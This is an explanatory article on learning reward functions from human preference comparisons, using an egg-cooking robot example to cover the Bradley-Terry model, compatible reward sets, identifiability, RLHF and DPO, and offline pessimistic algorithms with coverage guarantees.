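# Compatible Reward Identification and Policy Optimisation: Two Goals for Learning from Preference Queries

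## How does a machine learn a reward from comparisons?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that follows each action, and the rule that assigns it is called the reward function. Traditionally a programmer writes that rule. This is easy for a board game, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as 0, but harder for household jobs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The robot's reward has to be calculated from its sensor readings, and a simple formula that only roughly describes a good egg will often produce a robot that scores well without making the egg the person wanted.

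Someone who can't write a formula for the reward can still watch two attempts at a task and pick the better one. Preference-based reinforcement learning infers a reward from these choices.

### States, actions and returns

Suppose the robot has to cook an egg and then serve it. The egg has three possible states, which are raw, cooked and burnt. In every state the robot has two actions, to work quickly or to work carefully. A state-action pair is a state together with the action taken in it, so there are six pairs here, and S states and A actions give SA pairs in general. Cooking and serving are the two stages of the episode, and the number of stages is called the horizon, H, so here H is 2.

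The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. Careful cooking always turns the raw egg into a cooked one, while quick cooking burns it half the time. The states, actions, dynamics and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, the standard term, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses.

Suppose quick cooking earns a reward of 1, because breakfast comes sooner, and careful cooking earns 0. Serving a cooked egg earns 4 if the robot does it carefully and 3 if it rushes. Serving a burnt egg earns 0 either way.

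A trajectory is a sequence of H state-action pairs, one for each stage, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. If the robot cooks quickly, gets lucky and serves carefully, the return is 1 + 4 = 5. If it cooks quickly and burns the egg, the return is 1. If it cooks carefully and then serves carefully, the return is 0 + 4 = 4.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot can't control its luck, so it makes sense to judge a policy by its expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories it produces. A policy of cooking quickly and serving carefully has an expected return of 3, the average of its two possible returns, 5 and 1. Doing both carefully has an expected return of 4, the highest of any policy. A policy's regret is the difference between its true expected return and that of the best available policy, so the hurried policy has a regret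 of 1. The hurried policy can also produce the single breakfast with the highest return, so we need to distinguish the return of a trajectory from the expected return of a policy.

### Queries and answers

A query is a pair of trajectories shown to a person, who says which is better. The person could instead score each trajectory, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

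To learn anything from an answer, the machine needs some assumption about how answers depend on rewards. The usual one appears in the paper at the centre of this subject. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, write it as

P(first preferred) = g(return of the first − return of the second).

The function g turns a difference in returns into a probability. It never decreases, so a larger advantage in return never makes a trajectory less likely to be preferred. It also satisfies g(x) + g(−x) = 1, so the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1, and each is 1/2 when the returns are equal. The person's reply is a single random draw with these probabilities.

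This formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that a single number for each trajectory underlies the person's choices, an idea that Drago and colleagues take from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The second is that this number is a sum of rewards, which greatly reduces how many numbers are needed. The egg problem has 6 × 6 = 36 sequences of two state-action pairs (counting impossible ones, such as those that begin with a burnt egg), and an arbitrary scoring of trajectories would need a number for each. A reward function needs only one number for each pair at each stage, or 12 in total. As the horizon gets longer, the first count grows exponentially and the second linearly.

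Two choices of g matter for what follows. The step function equals 1 when the difference is positive, 0 when it is negative and 1/2 when it is zero. It describes a person who answers without noise, always preferring the trajectory with the higher return, however small the advantage. The sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and gives the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. In this model, a person nearly always recognises a large advantage but often misses a small one. Christiano and colleagues note the similarity to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the estimated probability that one beats the other.

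A smaller example than the egg shows how the two models differ. Suppose there is one state and one stage, with four options, W, X, Y and Z, whose true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each option is then a whole trajectory, and its reward is its return. The four options form six queries. The table gives the probability that the person picks the option with the higher reward.

| Gap in reward | Queries with this gap | Noise-free answers | Bradley-Terry model |
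|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and W, Y and X, Z and Y | 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 | Y and W, Z and X | 1 | 0.881 |
| 3 | Z and W | 1 | 0.953 |

Noise-free answers reveal only the order of the options, not the distances between their rewards. If the reward of Z were 300 instead of 3, the person would answer all six queries the same way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the distances can be inferred, but only from how often the person picks each option. A single answer in favour of X over W is weak evidence, because the person would give the opposite answer more than a quarter of the time. Many answers to the same query give a good estimate of p, the probability that the person picks X, and the inverse of the sigmoid, ln(p/(1 − p)), converts p into the reward gap. For example, a probability of 0.731 corresponds to a gap of 1.

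The Bradley-Terry model is a convenient approximation of how real people choose. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. This adjustment lowers the probability of choosing Z over W from 0.953 to about 0.907. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out another limit, which is that no single reward can reproduce circular preferences, where someone favours X over W, Y over X and W over Y.

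The most direct challenge is to the use of summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge the quality of the decisions they see as well as the rewards that followed. Their alternative keeps the sigmoid but applies it to the expected return lost through the choices in each trajectory. In the egg example, the lucky hurried breakfast has a return of 5 and the careful one has a return of 4, so the Bradley-Terry model on returns gives a probability of 0.731 that the person prefers the lucky breakfast. The hurried cook's choices lost 1 in expected return and the careful cook's lost nothing, so the alternative model gives a probability of 0.731 that the person prefers the careful breakfast.

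Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple grid world and found that their model predicted them better than the standard model did. The policies they trained with it also tended to fit people's preferences better. This is evidence against the standard assumption, at least for short clips cut from longer episodes, which can end just before a crash. The evidence is weaker for whole episodes, because the two models agree exactly when both trajectories begin in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Drago and colleagues use returns throughout, so their results hold for people who compare trajectories by their returns.

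### From answers to a policy

The usual way to learn from such answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The machine fits a reward model to the answers, then trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the rewards.

Fitting means choosing the rewards under which the observed answers are most probable. Suppose people answer the query between X and W 100 times, choosing X 73 times and W 27 times. For any candidate gap between the two rewards, the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability for each answer. The cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of misfit, is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the observed answers. A gap of 0 gives every answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 69.3. A gap of 3 implies about 95 choices of X in 100, so the 27 choices of W are improbable and the loss rises to 85.9. The loss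 reaches its minimum of 58.3 where the sigmoid equals 0.73, at a gap of ln(73/27), or about 0.99, which is close to the true gap of 1. A real reward model is a neural network that scores trajectories it has never seen, but its training minimises the same loss over all the answers.

RLHF is best known for its use in training chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for language models, because the two steps above need a model that can already respond to a user's questions. Developers first train that model, then fit a reward model to human preferences between its responses, and finally use reinforcement learning to make highly scored responses more likely. In the Bradley-Terry formula for this setting, the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. The problem then has a single stage, like the choice among W, X, Y and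 Z, but with far more options. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the new policy moves further from a reference policy. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the preferences.

According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The leading companies still use human comparisons. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs that crowd workers do to improve its models.

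The modern procedure comes from Christiano and colleagues, who worked with simulated robots and Atari games. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to answer. While the policy trained on the current reward estimate, the algorithm picked pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, sent them to a person and refitted the reward to all the answers so far. With 700 human answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward function, from 900 queries in less than an hour.

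In a side experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the beginning of training, fitted a reward to them, and let the policy train on it without further questions. The results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the same volley repeated endlessly. They attributed this to the policy's changing behaviour. As the policy improved, it reached situations that were rare or missing in the early clips, and the reward estimate captured only part of the true reward.

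Their remedy was to keep asking questions as the policy changed. A more ambitious one is to learn a reward that is correct everywhere, so that it doesn't matter how the policy changes, but this may not be worth the extra effort. The careful robot never holds a burnt egg. If its learned reward puts a burnt egg at −50 instead of 0, hurrying looks even worse than it is, and the robot keeps making the best breakfast it can. An error in the other direction can change the policy. If the learned reward puts a burnt egg at 10, the hurried policy appears to have an expected return of 8, against 4 for the careful one, so the robot switches to hurrying and starts to burn eggs.

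Drago and colleagues separate two goals that differ in where the learned reward must be right. In compatible reward identification, the learner seeks a reward that reproduces the person's preference probabilities for every pair of trajectories. In policy optimisation, the learner seeks a policy with high true return, and the learned reward may be wrong wherever that policy does not go.

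## What makes a reward compatible?

The true reward is never the only one that fits a person's answers. If we add 10 to the reward of each of the options W, X, Y and Z, every gap between them stays the same, so the model predicts the same answers. For this reason, Drago and colleagues set the learner a whole set of rewards as its target. A reward function r belongs to the compatible set if

P(first preferred) = g(return of the first under r − return of the second under r)

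for every pair of trajectories. The true reward always belongs to this set, provided that the person really does choose in the way the formula describes. For someone with circular preferences, the set would be empty.

No learner can ask about every pair of trajectories, so the definition also has a partial version. Given a set of queries, a reward is query-compatible if the equation holds for every query in that set. With no queries, every reward function qualifies. Each new query adds a condition, which can remove rewards from the query-compatible set but never add any. Once the queries include every pair, the query-compatible set is the same as the compatible set.

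The table shows how the set shrinks for the four options, whose true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The letter c stands for any number.

| Queries so far | Rewards that remain, Bradley-Terry model | Rewards that remain, noise-free answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any four numbers | Any four numbers |
| X and W | W = c, X = c + 1, Y and Z free | W < X, Y and Z free |
| Also Y and X | W = c, X = c + 1, Y = c + 2, Z free | W < X < Y, Z free |
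| Also Z and Y | W = c, X = c + 1, Y = c + 2, Z = c + 3 | W < X < Y < Z |
| All six | No further change | No further change |

Both definitions use the true preference probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a row of the table therefore describes what the learner knows after asking each query so many times that the observed frequencies match those probabilities exactly.

The last three queries change nothing, because the first three already imply their answers. Drago and colleagues call a query set sufficient if its query-compatible set equals the compatible set. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any query makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer queries. Every minimum set is minimal. For the four options, every minimal set is also minimum, because removing redundant queries from any sufficient set leaves three.

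Whether a set is sufficient depends on how people answer. The six queries give 20 possible sets of three. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 16 of them are sufficient, because any three queries that link all four options reveal every gap. The other four compare three options with one another and leave out the fourth. With noise-free answers, the only sufficient set is the one that compares each option with its neighbour in the true order. Comparing W with each of X, Y and Z, for example, shows only that W is the worst. The learner doesn't know in advance which options are neighbours, so it usually has to ask more than three questions.

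### What the answers leave open

When there are several stages, the Bradley-Terry model turns reward learning into a system of linear equations. Each preference probability gives the difference between two returns, and each return is a sum of unknown rewards. If both trajectories contain the same state-action pair at the same stage, its reward cancels out.

This makes it easy to isolate a single gap. In the egg problem, the learner can show two breakfasts in which one robot cooks quickly and the other carefully, but both end up with a cooked egg and serve it carefully. The difference in return is exactly the difference between the two cooking rewards. If both robots rush the serving instead, the query gives the same equation, and Drago and colleagues call the two queries equivalent.

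Each stage has six state-action pairs, and five gaps fix their rewards relative to one another but not their overall level. The egg problem has 12 rewards, so the answers determine 10 gaps and leave two constants undetermined, one for cooking and one for serving. In general, the answers determine H(SA − 1) gaps and leave H constants undetermined.

These constants don't change which policy is best. Suppose the learned reward is 10 too high for everything at the cooking stage and 3 too low for everything at the serving stage. Every trajectory passes through each stage once, so every return is 7 too high. Every policy's expected return is therefore also 7 too high, whatever the dynamics are.

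Noise-free answers determine much less about the reward. A compatible reward only has to rank all trajectories correctly, so any four increasing numbers are compatible for W, X, Y and Z. With several stages, the ranking also gives some information about trade-offs. Hurrying both stages of breakfast without burning the egg returns 1 + 3 = 4, and so does taking care over both. The person has no preference between these breakfasts, so every compatible reward must give quick cooking the same advantage over careful cooking as it gives careful serving over rushed serving.

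Other gaps can vary. The true reward for serving a cooked egg in a rush is 3 higher than for serving a burnt one. If we keep the two equal gaps at 1, this third gap could be 1.1 or 300 without changing the order of any breakfasts that start with a raw egg and end with a cooked or burnt one.

When outcomes don't depend on chance, the order of the trajectories is enough to find the best policy, which is the one that produces the best available trajectory. When they do, the order may not be enough. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, give an example with three trajectories. One policy produces the best trajectory half the time and the middle one half the time. A second policy produces the best one 80% of the time and the worst one 20% of the time. If the trajectories are worth 4, 2 and 0, the first policy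 has an expected value of 3 and the second has 3.2, so the second is better. If the worst trajectory is worth −2 instead, the order is the same, but the second policy's value falls to 2.8 and the first is better.

They also prove that one policy is at least as good as another under every compatible scoring exactly when, for every n, it is at least as likely to produce one of the n best trajectories. The risky policy is more likely to produce the best trajectory, but the steady one is more likely to produce one of the best two, so the order alone doesn't determine which policy is better.

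A noisy person teaches the learner more than a perfectly consistent one, because the frequency of mistakes shows how large each gap is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Picking the worse option one time in ten, however large the gap, also satisfies the conditions on g. But the person would then pick the better option with probability 0.9 in all six queries about W, X, Y and Z, and the learner could infer only the order from the frequencies.

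Even when the learner assumes the right form of noise, it also needs the right noise strength. Skalse and colleagues multiply the difference in return by a parameter β, which is larger for people who make fewer mistakes. Suppose a person's β is 2, the learner assumes 1, and the returns of X and W differ by 1. The person chooses X over W with probability 0.881, from which the learner infers a difference of 2. It doubles every other difference too, so the learned reward has the wrong scale, although the same policy is still best.

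Gambles can measure gaps in reward without any noise in the person's answers. The learner could offer a person a choice between X for certain and a gamble that gives Z with probability q and W otherwise. If W, X and Z are worth 0, 1 and 3, the gamble is worth 3q on average. A person who judges gambles by their average reward will switch from X to the gamble when q passes 1/3, which places X a third of the way from W to Z.

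### Comparing sequences that can never happen

The result that only one constant per stage stays undetermined assumes that the learner can show a person any sequence of H state-action pairs. Drago and colleagues count every such sequence as a trajectory, even if the environment could never produce it. In the egg problem, this includes a breakfast where the robot cooks the egg carefully and then serves it burnt.

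Suppose we change the egg problem so that quick cooking always burns the egg. Serving the burnt egg still earns 0, so a hurried breakfast now returns 1. A reward function that gives −4 for quick cooking and 5 for serving a burnt egg also returns 1 for the hurried breakfast, and it leaves the returns of the other breakfasts unchanged. If people compare only breakfasts that can happen, their answers can't distinguish this reward function from the true one.

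This is an example of potential shaping. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with a potential of 0 once the episode is over. We then change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. In the egg problem, γ is 1, the burnt egg has a potential of −5, and every other state has a potential of 0. Quick cooking loses 5 by leading to the burnt egg, and serving that egg gains the 5 back. The potentials cancel in this way along any trajectory, except for the potential of the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, all returns change by the same amount and the person's preferences stay the same.

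The difference appears when a query includes an impossible trajectory. For example, the learner might show a person two breakfasts that both begin with careful cooking. One ends with a burnt egg, which careful cooking cannot produce, and the other ends with a cooked egg, carefully served. Their true returns are 0 and 4, so under the Bradley-Terry model the person chooses the cooked egg with probability 0.982. The shaped reward gives returns of 5 and 4, which imply a probability of only 0.269.

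Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains undetermined about the reward when people compare only possible trajectories. In their setting, episodes can go on forever, and the reward depends on the transition, which is a state, an action and the next state. A fragment is a stretch of a trajectory, of any length and from any starting point. A whole trajectory begins in one of the environment's starting states, and a transition is unreachable if no whole trajectory contains it. The table summarises their results for unlimited data. Potential shaping here means shaping with the same potential for all starting states.

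| What people compare | Answers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Possible fragments | Bradley-Terry model | The rewards of impossible transitions |
| Possible whole trajectories | Bradley-Terry model | Potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Possible fragments | Noise-free | The scale and the rewards of impossible transitions, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero |
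| Possible whole trajectories | Noise-free | At least potential shaping, the scale and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Gambles over possible whole trajectories | Noise-free | Potential shaping, the scale and the rewards of unreachable transitions |

Of everything in the table, noisy comparisons of fragments narrow down the reward the most. They determine even its additive constant, because fragments can differ in length. For example, comparing a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, shows whether the step's reward is positive or negative. In the setting of Drago and colleagues, all trajectories have the same length, so adding a constant to the rewards of a whole stage never changes the answers.

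Most of the remaining ambiguity in the reward doesn't matter when the goal is only to find the best policy for the same environment. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best. In the changed egg problem, the shaped reward still gives hurrying a return of 1 and taking care a return of 4. Skalse and colleagues also studied several kinds of demonstration, and they conclude that most of their data sources are good enough for this purpose. Noise-free comparisons are the notable exception, because the order of the trajectories may not determine the best policy when the environment involves chance. A reward that is wrong about burnt eggs could still lead to a bad policy in a different kitchen.

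For a chatbot, it is fairly realistic to assume that people can be shown any sequence, since developers can write down any combination of prompt and response. For a robot, someone would have to build the impossible scene in a simulator. It is also unclear how people would judge a sequence in which a carefully cooked egg is suddenly burnt. They might well assume that something happened off camera and judge that instead. Drago and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation of their work and suggest that future methods should collect trajectories by acting in the environment.

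### Why the reward has to be a sum

The definition of compatibility also assumes that a trajectory's value is a sum of rewards. Drago and colleagues point out that if each of the (SA)^H trajectories instead had a separate value, called a utility, every trajectory would have to appear in at least one query. A trajectory that was never compared with another could have any utility.

Each query contains only two trajectories, so the learner would need at least half as many queries as there are trajectories. With six state-action pairs and ten stages, there are about 60 million trajectories, so the learner would need at least 30 million queries. If the utility is a sum of rewards, the learner has only 50 gaps to find.

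Real preferences don't always fit a sum. Imagine a person who wants careful serving after careful cooking, but who would rather have the whole breakfast quickly if the robot has already rushed the cooking. If nothing burns, this person ranks the four breakfasts as follows, from best to worst:

1. careful cooking, careful serving
2. careful cooking, quick serving
3. quick cooking, quick serving
4. quick cooking, careful serving

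No sum of rewards can produce this order. In a sum, careful serving adds the same amount however the robot cooked, so it can't be an advantage in one case and a disadvantage in the other.

Drago and colleagues (2025) approximate such preferences using the complete ranking. They search jointly for a utility for each trajectory and a reward function whose returns come as close as possible to these utilities. The utilities must respect the ranking, assign 1 to the best trajectory and 0 to the worst, and keep a minimum gap between neighbours. The remaining error, η*, is the sum of the squared differences between the returns and the utilities. If it is zero, the reward reproduces the ranking exactly. Otherwise, a policy optimal for the reward loses at most 2√η* in expected utility.

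For the four breakfasts and a minimum gap of 0.1, the best utilities are 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the closest reward function gives returns of 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. Each return is off by 0.05, so η* is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, and the guarantee limits the loss to 0.2. Under this reward the robot cooks carefully, but both ways of serving give the same return. If it rushes the serving, it loses 0.1 in utility, which is within the limit.

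This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it applies only to the utilities that the method chose, which are among the easiest to approximate of all those that fit the ranking. The person's real utilities could be 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which give the same ranking, but then a robot that rushes the serving loses 0.8. The method also shows how good a summed reward can be, but it doesn't make long problems easier to solve because it needs a variable for every trajectory. Drago and colleagues relied on this theorem when they wrote in 2026 that a summed reward causes only a "slight performance suboptimality", but the loss is slight only if the sum comes close to what the person really values.

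### Pairs that people call incomparable

So far, the person has always picked one of the two trajectories. In practice, people sometimes say they can't choose. Christiano and colleagues discarded such pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model only gives probabilities for picking one trajectory or the other.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, July 2026) treats these answers as information. A person can say that the first trajectory is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. People might answer "incomparable" because the question is unclear, but the paper concentrates on cases where two objectives conflict, such as when one breakfast arrives sooner and the other tastes better.

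In their model, each trajectory has a separate utility for each objective. The probability of each of the four answers is proportional to e raised to that answer's score. The score for preferring the first trajectory is half the sum, across objectives, of its advantages over the second, and the score for preferring the second is the negative of this. The score for "equally good" is a constant. The score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of the advantages, so it is high when one trajectory is much better on one objective and much worse on another.

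For example, suppose a person compares two breakfasts on speed and taste, with the score for "equally good" set to 1, the baseline for "incomparable" to 0 and the sensitivity to conflict to 1. If the first breakfast is better by 3 on both objectives, the person is about 84% likely to prefer it. If it is better by 3 on speed but worse by 3 on taste, the person is about 94% likely to call the pair incomparable. With a single objective and without the "equally good" and "incomparable" answers, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

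With the extra answers, the learner can no longer recover everything about the reward. If the comparisons are varied enough, the answers determine the sum of the objectives, but they determine the conflict between objectives only up to its scale, because a person gives the same answers whether the conflict is large or they are very sensitive to it. With two objectives, the learner also can't tell which is which, so it might swap speed and taste.

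With three or more objectives, infinitely many rewards fit the answers equally well, because the model uses only the sum and the spread of the advantages. Advantages of 6, 0 and 0 have the same sum and spread as advantages of 4, 4 and −2, so the learner can't determine whether a breakfast is better in one respect or better in two and worse in a third.

The designer has to specify the number of objectives. When the designer doesn't know it, finding the smallest number that explains a given set of preferences is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Fitting the model is also harder than fitting the Bradley-Terry model, because the search can get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

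### Compatibility with demonstrations

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses the term "reward compatibility" differently, for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's reward function from demonstrations rather than comparisons between trajectories. For a given reward function, it measures how much lower the expected return of the expert's policy is than that of the best policy. The smaller the difference, the more compatible the reward is with the demonstrations.

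In their example, an expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and chooses the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup doesn't quite explain this choice, but the expert loses only 0.01 by not choosing the cake. If the muffin earns 0 and the cake still earns 1, the expert loses 1, so this reward is much less compatible. Drago and colleagues, by contrast, treat a reward as either compatible or not.

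A reward can also be compatible with an expert's demonstration without matching a person's preferences. If an expert chooses Z from the four options, a reward of 1 for Z and 0 for the others is perfectly compatible with that choice. So is a reward of 0 for all four, because the expert loses nothing by choosing Z. Neither reward reproduces a person's preferences among W, X and Y, so neither belongs to the compatible set of Drago and colleagues.

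Earlier work looked for the exact set of rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. Lazzati and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, finding this set takes at least as many samples of the expert's behaviour as there are states, which is impractical for a task such as driving. They therefore introduced degrees of compatibility.

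## What does the weaker goal ask for, and what does it promise?

Policy optimisation asks for a policy with low regret in one given environment. If J(π) is the true expected return of a policy π, and π* is the best available policy, the learner has to find a policy π̂ for which

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε,

where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. People's answers are partly random, and an unlucky set of answers can mislead any learner. The condition therefore only has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ such as 0.05. In the egg problem, the hurried policy has a regret of 1, so a tolerance of 1 allows it and a tolerance of 0.5 rules it out.

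This condition doesn't mention the learned reward. It also refers to a single set of dynamics, so it promises nothing about a different kitchen.

### Why part of the reward is enough

Drago and colleagues sort policy optimisation methods into two groups, RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO has no separate reward model, but it still relies on a reward implicit in the policy's probabilities.

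Suppose a chatbot can give four responses, W, X, Y and Z, with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the reference policy picks each with probability 1/4. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, at strength 1, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by e raised to the response's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1, giving about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. The logarithm of 0.64/0.24 is about 1, which is the reward gap between Z and Y, so the reward gaps can be recovered from the policy's probabilities. DPO uses this relation to write the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of the policy, then looks for the policy under which the observed answers are most probable.

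For both methods, some errors in the reward are harmless. In RLHF, let Ĵ(π) be a policy's expected return under the learned reward. Reinforcement learning picks the policy π̂ with the highest Ĵ, so Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*), and it follows that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The regret is at most the amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy, plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen policy. In the egg problem, both amounts are zero if the learned reward assigns a burnt egg −50. If it assigns a burnt egg 10, it overrates the hurried policy by 5, so the bound is 5, while the actual regret is 1.

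In DPO too, an error in the implicit reward of the worst response, W, lowers the chatbot's expected reward only if the implicit reward is too high. If it is 3.5 too low, the chatbot gives W 0.1% of the time instead of 3%, and its expected reward rises from 2.49 to 2.57. If it is 3.5 too high, the chatbot gives W more than half the time, and its expected reward falls to 1.23.

Drago and colleagues require the reward to be accurate only where the optimal policy goes. The inequality shows that the reward also mustn't be so high elsewhere that another policy looks better.

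### Planning for the least favourable reward

A learner can guard against overrating by assuming the worst about whatever the answers leave open. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm called FREEHAND. It works offline, from a fixed set of N answered queries, and its basic version assumes that the learner knows the dynamics. The designer first chooses a class of candidate reward functions, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. The algorithm then has three steps:

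1. Find the candidate under which the observed answers are most probable.
2. Keep every candidate that explains the answers almost as well, meaning that its log-likelihood is within a fixed allowance of the best one. These are the plausible rewards.
3. For each policy, find the plausible reward that makes it look worst compared with a reference, and output the policy whose worst case is best.

The reference is a distribution over trajectories, usually the one that produced the first or the second trajectory of each query. FREEHAND needs it because answers give information only about differences in return.

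Suppose W is the reference, and people compare X with W 100 times and choose X 73 times. Nobody compares Y or Z with anything. Apart from these comparisons, the learner knows only that all four rewards lie between 0 and 3. The best-fitting gap between the rewards of X and W is 0.99. With an allowance of 2, every gap between 0.56 and 1.46 remains plausible, and Y and Z could each have any reward from 0 to 3.

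| Policy | Least favourable plausible case | Advantage over W in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Always W | Any | 0 |
| Always X | X is only 0.56 better than W | 0.56 |
| Always Y | Y = 0 and W = 2.44 | −2.44 |
| Always Z | Z = 0 and W = 2.44 | −2.44 |

FREEHAND picks X. An ordinary reward model would also assign some reward to Y and Z, but no answer supports those rewards, so the robot might pick Y or Z for no good reason. That would have been lucky here, because both are truly better than X. FREEHAND's caution leaves it 2 below Z, but the data support its policy.

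The last step is computationally hard in general because it searches over policies and rewards together. For practical use, Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on plausible rewards with a penalty on rewards that fit the answers badly. When the learner doesn't know the dynamics, a second version of FREEHAND also keeps a set of plausible dynamics and plans for the least favourable combination of reward and dynamics.

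### What the data have to cover

FREEHAND's guarantee compares its output with a target policy, which can be the best policy or any other. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(target) − J(π̂) ≤ √(c · C² · κ² · L / N).

Here c is a constant and L measures the size of the class of candidate rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, L is roughly proportional to d. The factor κ depends on how people answer, and C is the coverage coefficient. Since N is under the square root, halving the tolerance takes four times as many answers. The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is one of the candidates and that all returns lie in a known range.

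The coverage coefficient C measures how large a candidate's error about the target policy can be relative to its error on the data. For each candidate, we divide its average error about the difference in return between the target's trajectories and the reference's by its root-mean-square error about the differences in the queries. C is the largest value of this ratio over all candidates, or 0 if the ratio is never positive.

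Suppose every query compares X with W, and the reference is W. If the target is X, the two errors are the same and C is 1. If the target is Z, a candidate can be exactly right about every query and still wrong about Z, so C is infinite and there is no guarantee. Now suppose the target is still Z, but one query in ten compares Z with W and the rest compare X with W. A candidate that is wrong only about Z, by an amount e, has a typical error of e × √0.1 on the data. C is then √10, and the learner needs ten times as many answers as it would if every query compared Z with W.

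When the reference is the target's own behaviour, C is 0. If the people who collected the data already had a decent policy, FREEHAND can use that policy's trajectories as the reference, and the output is then guaranteed to be at least as good as that policy.

This kind of coverage concerns whole trajectories. If the class of candidates is very rich, C² can be as large as the highest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under the data distribution. Suppose the data come from a robot that chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of ten stages, and the target policy always takes the first action. Each of the target's state-action pairs appears in half of the data, so the ratio for each pair is 2. The target's complete trajectory appears on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trajectories, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024.

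Zhan and colleagues proved that covering each state-action pair, which would be much less demanding, is not enough in general. When only the ratio for pairs is bounded, there are cases where no method's expected regret goes to zero, however many answers it receives. This holds even if the return is a sum of rewards.

The egg problem shows how this can happen. Suppose quick cooking never burns the egg, and the data contain only two kinds of breakfast. In one, the robot cooks carefully and serves quickly, and in the other it cooks quickly and serves carefully. One person gives care a reward of 1 and speed 0 at both stages, and another person does the opposite. Both are indifferent between the two breakfasts, so their answers look the same. But the first person's best breakfast is the second person's worst, so any policy the robot learns has a regret of at least 1 for one of them. This happens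 even though the data include every way of cooking and every way of serving, because no breakfast in the data is careful at both stages or quick at both.

A result from June 2026 shows when pairs are enough. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study a method called OPAC, which fits a reward to the answers, estimates the value of its current policy pessimistically, improves the policy a little, and repeats. When each stage's reward lies between 0 and 1, they bound the regret by a quantity of the order of

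H² √(C_sa / n),

where n is the number of answered queries and C_sa is the highest ratio for a single state-action pair. For the coin-tossing robot, C_sa is 2 instead of 1,024. The bound also contains constants that depend on the Bradley-Terry model and the range of returns.

Ren and Xie's setting seems to differ from that of Zhan and colleagues mainly in where the data come from. A single policy produces both trajectories in every query, and it chooses each action based only on the current state. Such a policy couldn't produce only the two breakfasts above. How it serves the cooked egg can't depend on how it cooked it, so it would sometimes take care at both steps or hurry at both, and people's answers about those breakfasts would show whether they value care or speed. Ren and Xie also assume that the reward is a sum and that the learner's models can represent the values it has to estimate.

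Their condition is much easier to meet, but long tasks can still require many trajectories. They prove that a learner may need on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories when it gets a single score for each trajectory's total reward, so a task twice as long can take 16 times as many. The known lower bound for learners that see the reward after every action is on the order of H³/ε².

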